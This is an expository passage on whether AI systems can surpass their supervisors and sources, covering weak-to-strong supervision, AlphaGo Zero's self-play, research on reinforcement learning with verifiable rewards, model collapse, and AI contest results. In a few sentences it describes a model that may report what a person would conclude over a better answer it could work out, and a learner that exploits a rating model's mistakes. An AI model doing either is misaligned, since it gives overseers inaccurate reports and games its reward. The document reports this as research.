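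They also suspect that future systems will copy their supervisors' mistakes more easily than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 had not trained on the output of small language models, so it had little practice in predicting their errors. A system trained on human writing gets constant practice in predicting what people will say, including their errors. Training such a system on human judgments might teach it to report what a person would conclude, even when it could work out a better answer. Both differences suggest that the experiments make the problem look easier than it is.

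The comparison could also be too pessimistic because the weak model in these experiments only supplies labels. Human supervisors can consult one another, spend longer on hard cases, break a problem into parts, or use other AI systems to point out flaws. Burns and colleagues regard such methods as complementary to theirs. They also suggest testing the analogy directly by having young schoolchildren supervise a strong model, which would show whether human mistakes are easier to copy than those of a small network.

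The researchers in that experiment needed the correct answers to calculate PGR, compare methods and discover that long training does harm. People supervising a system on questions they cannot answer would have no ceiling to compare it with. If the system disagreed with them, they would need another way to find out which was right.

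## Learning from outcomes instead of teachers

A learner can sometimes find out what is right without asking anyone. A chess player whose attack fails learns something from losing, even if she has no coach. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do what scored well. The score can come from a verifier, which is anything that checks whether an attempt succeeded, such as the rules of a game, a proof checker or a test suite. The people who build or use the verifier don't have to be able to do the task themselves.

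### Samuel's checkers program

In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described a checkers program that had learned, in eight or ten hours of play, to play better than he did. It scored each position by weighting and adding up features such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move. To choose a move, it looked several moves ahead and compared the scores of the positions it could reach. The program also used this search to improve its scoring. If a position scored well but led to trouble three moves later, the score had been too high, so the program changed its weights.

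Samuel's method, though, mostly adjusted the program's scores to match its own later scores rather than the results of games. A program that gave every position the same score would match its later scores perfectly but play terribly. To discourage this, Samuel fixed the weight for being ahead in pieces, which usually goes with winning. Useless scoring was still possible, and the program sometimes got worse with practice. Samuel also wrote the list of features himself, so the program could learn how much each one mattered but could not add new ones.

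### AlphaGo Zero's self-play loop

DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned partly from human games, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes how the program began with random moves and improved by playing against itself (self-play). The process repeats five steps.

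1. A neural network takes in the board and gives each possible move a probability. These probabilities are its policy. It also estimates who will win.
2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which follow promising moves and likely replies. Moves that turn out well receive more simulations, so each move's share of the simulations is usually a better guide than the policy.
3. The program chooses moves for both sides according to these shares until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
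4. Training moves the network's probabilities toward the shares from the search, and its estimates toward the actual result.
5. The improved network plays the next games and guides a better search.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 70 percent and move B 10 percent. The search starts with A, finds a strong reply that the network had not accounted for, and shifts to B. If B ends up with 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations, training will move B's probability toward 75 percent, its share of the simulations. In similar positions later, the search can start with B and go deeper.

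If *p* stands for the network's probabilities, π for the shares from the search, *v* for the predicted result and *z* for the actual one (+1 for a win and −1 for a loss), training reduces

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

along with a small penalty for large weights. The result *z* ties the program's estimates to who really won, which Samuel's method mostly lacked.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse, so playing like an expert was not the best way to win.

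Self-play can still leave gaps in a program's skill, because the program learns mostly about positions that its own play leads to. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a new program to exploit KataGo, a Go program that had learned by self-play. Human amateurs could beat this new program, yet it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo.

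### Whether a verifier is a source

The winner of a game of Go is at most one bit of information, so the results of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games supplied at most about 0.6 megabytes. The rules of Go might count as a source, since AlphaGo Zero learned from them, but they contain no skill at the game, so any program that plays sensibly exceeds them. It is more useful to ask what people had to know to build the verifier.

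| Verifier | What people had to know | Can it approve something nobody could do before? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of Go | How to tell who won | Yes |
| Proof checker | The rules of logic | Yes |
| Test suite | What a program should do in some cases | Yes, but it may also approve a faulty program |
| Answer key | The answers | Only a new way of reaching a known answer |
| Model trained on people's ratings | Which answers people prefer | Yes, but unreliably |

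*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, separates the last kind of verifier, a model trained on ratings, from the rest. A program that checks a result gives the same score every time, and flattery can't change that score. A model trained on ratings only approximates what people want, so a learner can exploit its mistakes during training. Such a model is clearly a source, much like the weak supervisors of language models. An answer key is also a source, since its author knew every answer in it, but a learner trained on the key may later answer questions that aren't in it.

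### What pass@k measures

Developers now use verifiers to train language models, mostly with answer keys for mathematics and test suites for code. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several solutions to each problem, the verifier marks them right or wrong, and training makes the model more likely to produce correct ones. The base model has already learned from a vast amount of human text, so RLVR might give it a new ability or only make an existing one more reliable.

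To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds on 2 percent of tries will succeed at least once in 100 tries with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. If training raises that 2 percent to 80 percent, the model may seem to have learned something new when it has only become more reliable at something it could already do occasionally.

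Training can even raise the score for one try while lowering it for many. In this invented example, a test has two problems.

| | Problem X, one try | Problem Y, one try | Average, one try | Average, 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 30% | 16% | 93% |
| After training | 0% | 90% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer and cannot check it, but it can no longer solve problem X.

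### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of mathematical and scientific problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries per problem. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on single tries at the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries fell.

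With enough tries, a model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. In one set of school mathematics problems, the base model answered 25 correctly at least once but less than 5 percent of the time, and for 24 of those it gave at least one valid solution. The base model also gave fairly high probability to solutions written by the trained model, but they tested this on only two problems. By contrast, training a model on solutions from a stronger one raised its score at every value of *k*.

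*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* supports their view. The 2026 paper examined 29 school problems that a small model got right only after RLVR, and the base model solved all 29 within 64 tries.

RLVR has difficulty with problems that a model almost never solves, for a reason that Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain. A common method gives each solution a credit of

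(its score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If two of eight solutions are right, each right one gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from their scores. If the model solves a problem 2 percent of the time, all eight of its attempts will fail 85 percent of the time.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that losses can also be unavoidable. A model that uses one method more often must use others less. If each method is the only way to solve some problem, any change that raises the average single-try score must make the model worse at some problem. The proof assumes a list of methods fixed at the start, so it does not show whether training could produce a new one. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" is therefore too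 strong.

### Evidence that training adds an ability

Researchers at Nvidia suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The trained model did better than the starting model at many values of *k* and solved some puzzles that the starting model never solved. It improved most on tasks where the starting model was weak, and on some mathematics tests it did not improve at large *k*.

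Such a mixed collection of problems makes it hard to tell how a model found a new strategy. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) therefore used a single family of puzzles, based on a game about building factories that sort robots. They invented a programming language for the solutions so that the model could not have seen any before. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 tries at each.

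Ordinary RLVR did not help because every attempt failed. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, before returning to rewarding only complete success. The model solved less than 1 percent of the puzzles for about 450 steps, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100 percent.

Given 12,800 failures, the base model's average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so one could still call the ability latent, but only in the sense that a machine that types at random can solve the puzzles too. Cindy once drew ball 58 from a bag of 10,000, but she had no ability to do so, and the same seems true of a model that might succeed once in many thousands of tries. The result is therefore good evidence of a new ability, though it depended on people designing a more informative score. On a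 different set of programming tasks, trained models could handle harder problems and new combinations, but they usually failed when a problem needed a quite different approach.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what the models had learned before RLVR. RLVR made the models more reliable on problems of that length but did not increase the number they could solve in 128 tries. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, raised the share of longer problems they could solve in 128 tries by up to 42 percentage points. Training on problems that were much too hard gave no such benefit. These results would explain much of the disagreement, because Yue and colleagues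 tested mathematics and programming, which base models have already been trained on extensively.

### Results from 2026

Later studies have tried other tasks. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), Zhai, Shao and colleagues trained a model to answer questions by searching a few paragraphs of text. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write specifications, which state precisely what a program should do. Cai and colleagues trained five models on mathematics, with and without some help from a teacher.

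| Model and task | Tries | Solved before RLVR | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, two searches in sequence | 64 | 77% | 81% |
| Same model, mathematics without searching | 64 | 84% | 84% |
| 27 billion parameters, program specifications | 256 | 85.7% | 96.3% |
| Five models of 7 to 8 billion, mathematics | 256 | 49.0% | 48.5% |
| Same five, with some solutions from a teacher | 256 | 49.0% | 58.8% |

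The gain in searching comes from six questions, five the model learned to solve and one it could no longer solve. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen 22 percent of the time. Zhai and colleagues have better evidence that the model learned more from outcomes than it would have from examples. When they trained the same base model to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 training questions, it solved 73 percent of the two-search questions. The model trained on outcomes solved nine questions that the model trained on examples missed, and missed one that the other solved.

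For program specifications, the trained model solved 33 problems that its starting model did not, and failed one that the starting model had solved. The gap between the two models narrowed from 13.0 to 10.6 points as the number of tries doubled from 128 to 256, so more tries might narrow it further.

Ordinary RLVR in mathematics produced a small average change, but results varied widely between models. Averaged over three tests, the share of problems solved within 256 tries rose by about 14 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and fell by about 15 for Llama-3.1-8B. Using the teacher's solutions made the gains more consistent, but the models were then no longer learning from outcomes alone.

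*KARL* (2026) reports that a model trained to search for information did better in two tries than its base model did in 16. This is a large practical gain, but 16 tries are too few to show that the base model lacked the ability. A model that succeeds on 2 percent of its tries has a 72 percent chance of failing all 16.

### Choosing methods and combining them

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, studied what this kind of training changes. They disguised arithmetic problems with invented symbols and taught a small model to work forward from the start, backward from the result, or either way. The better method depends on the problem. They then used reinforcement learning on longer problems. A model taught both methods learned which to use, and its score rose from 47 to about 96 percent. One taught only the forward method stayed at about 58 percent and never learned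 to work backward.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that a model could not learn to chain problems together unless it had first seen chains of two. They note that Yuan and colleagues (2025) had reached a different result, in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it already had. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on separate mathematical skills rarely combined them. However, in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers, and the models then solved larger problems with new arrangements of steps.

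Practice at combining skills seems to help. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems improved performance on three-part ones. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while training on separate skills carried over less well to combined tasks.

### Learning from one's own output without a check

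AlphaGo Zero trained on games it had played against itself, but the rules of Go determined which side had won each one. Without any such check, a model that trains on its own output can lose what it had learned. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which a language model was trained on Wikipedia text and then generated new text to train the next model, and so on. Later models predicted real text less accurately and produced less varied text, a decline called model collapse.

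Rare things disappear first because a sample is more likely to miss them. A word that makes up 1 percent of a language will be missing from about 37 percent of random 100-word samples (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A model that learns only from such a sample will never use the word, and neither will models trained only on its output. The chains of adults who learned invented languages lost words in a similar way.

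Developers can avoid model collapse by keeping the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compares models trained only on their predecessor's output with models trained on the original data and the output of every earlier generation. For linear regression, the paper calculates how the error grows over *n* generations, as a multiple of the first generation's error.

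| What each generation learns from | Error after *n* generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest output | *n* | 10 |
| The original data and all output so far | At most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*² | At most 1.55 |

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, however many generations there are. Each new batch of output is a smaller share of the whole, so its errors matter less. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also found that keeping the data prevented collapse in language and image models. However, this only prevents decline and does not make a model better than its sources.

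A verifier can do that by rejecting bad attempts, but it does not prevent the loss of variety. It rewards common and rare correct methods equally, so the common ones can crowd out the rare ones. This may partly explain why pass@256 fell in Yue and colleagues' experiments while the single-try success rate rose.

### Against the best human programmers and mathematicians

In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat an OpenAI model in the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a programming contest in Tokyo. Contestants in that division look for the best solution they can find to an open-ended problem. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to enter the algorithmic division, which requires exact and efficient solutions.

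Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI won both the heuristic and algorithmic divisions in 2026. The organizers had chosen a heuristic problem that they hoped would favor people. In the algorithmic division, OpenAI's system solved all five problems in seven hours, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. The organizers ran the contest and gave the awards, so the result does not rely on OpenAI's own claims.

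The contest shows that the system was better than leading programmers under a time limit. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score on the heuristic problem, and problem setters normally have solutions to the algorithmic ones. So the result is not evidence that the system can do things that no person could do with more time. It also does not show how much of the system's skill came from reinforcement learning and how much from reading human-written code.

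The evidence in mathematics varies more in how independent it is.

| Claim | Who checked it |
|---|---|
| A Google DeepMind model scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal | The Olympiad's own graders |
| An OpenAI model got the same score | Three former medalists whom OpenAI asked to grade it |
| GPT-5 solved several open problems in October 2025 | Mathematicians, who found that it had located existing solutions in old papers |
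| GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős | The mathematician Terence Tao, who reported that it did so "more or less autonomously" |

The models did not exceed the best human scores at the Olympiad, because they solved five problems and several students solved all six. The last two claims come from The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*, which also reports Tao's caution that a problem may have stayed open for 50 years because few people tried it. At the beginning of 2026, Tao estimated that AI tools could solve 1 or 2 percent of open problems with little human help.

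Some results can be checked without expert judgment. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and a verifier scores them, had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The best general method previously known, which dated from 1969, needed 49. Working through the algebra confirms the new method is correct. The language models had learned to program from human code, and people had written the verifier, but none of those people had supplied the method.
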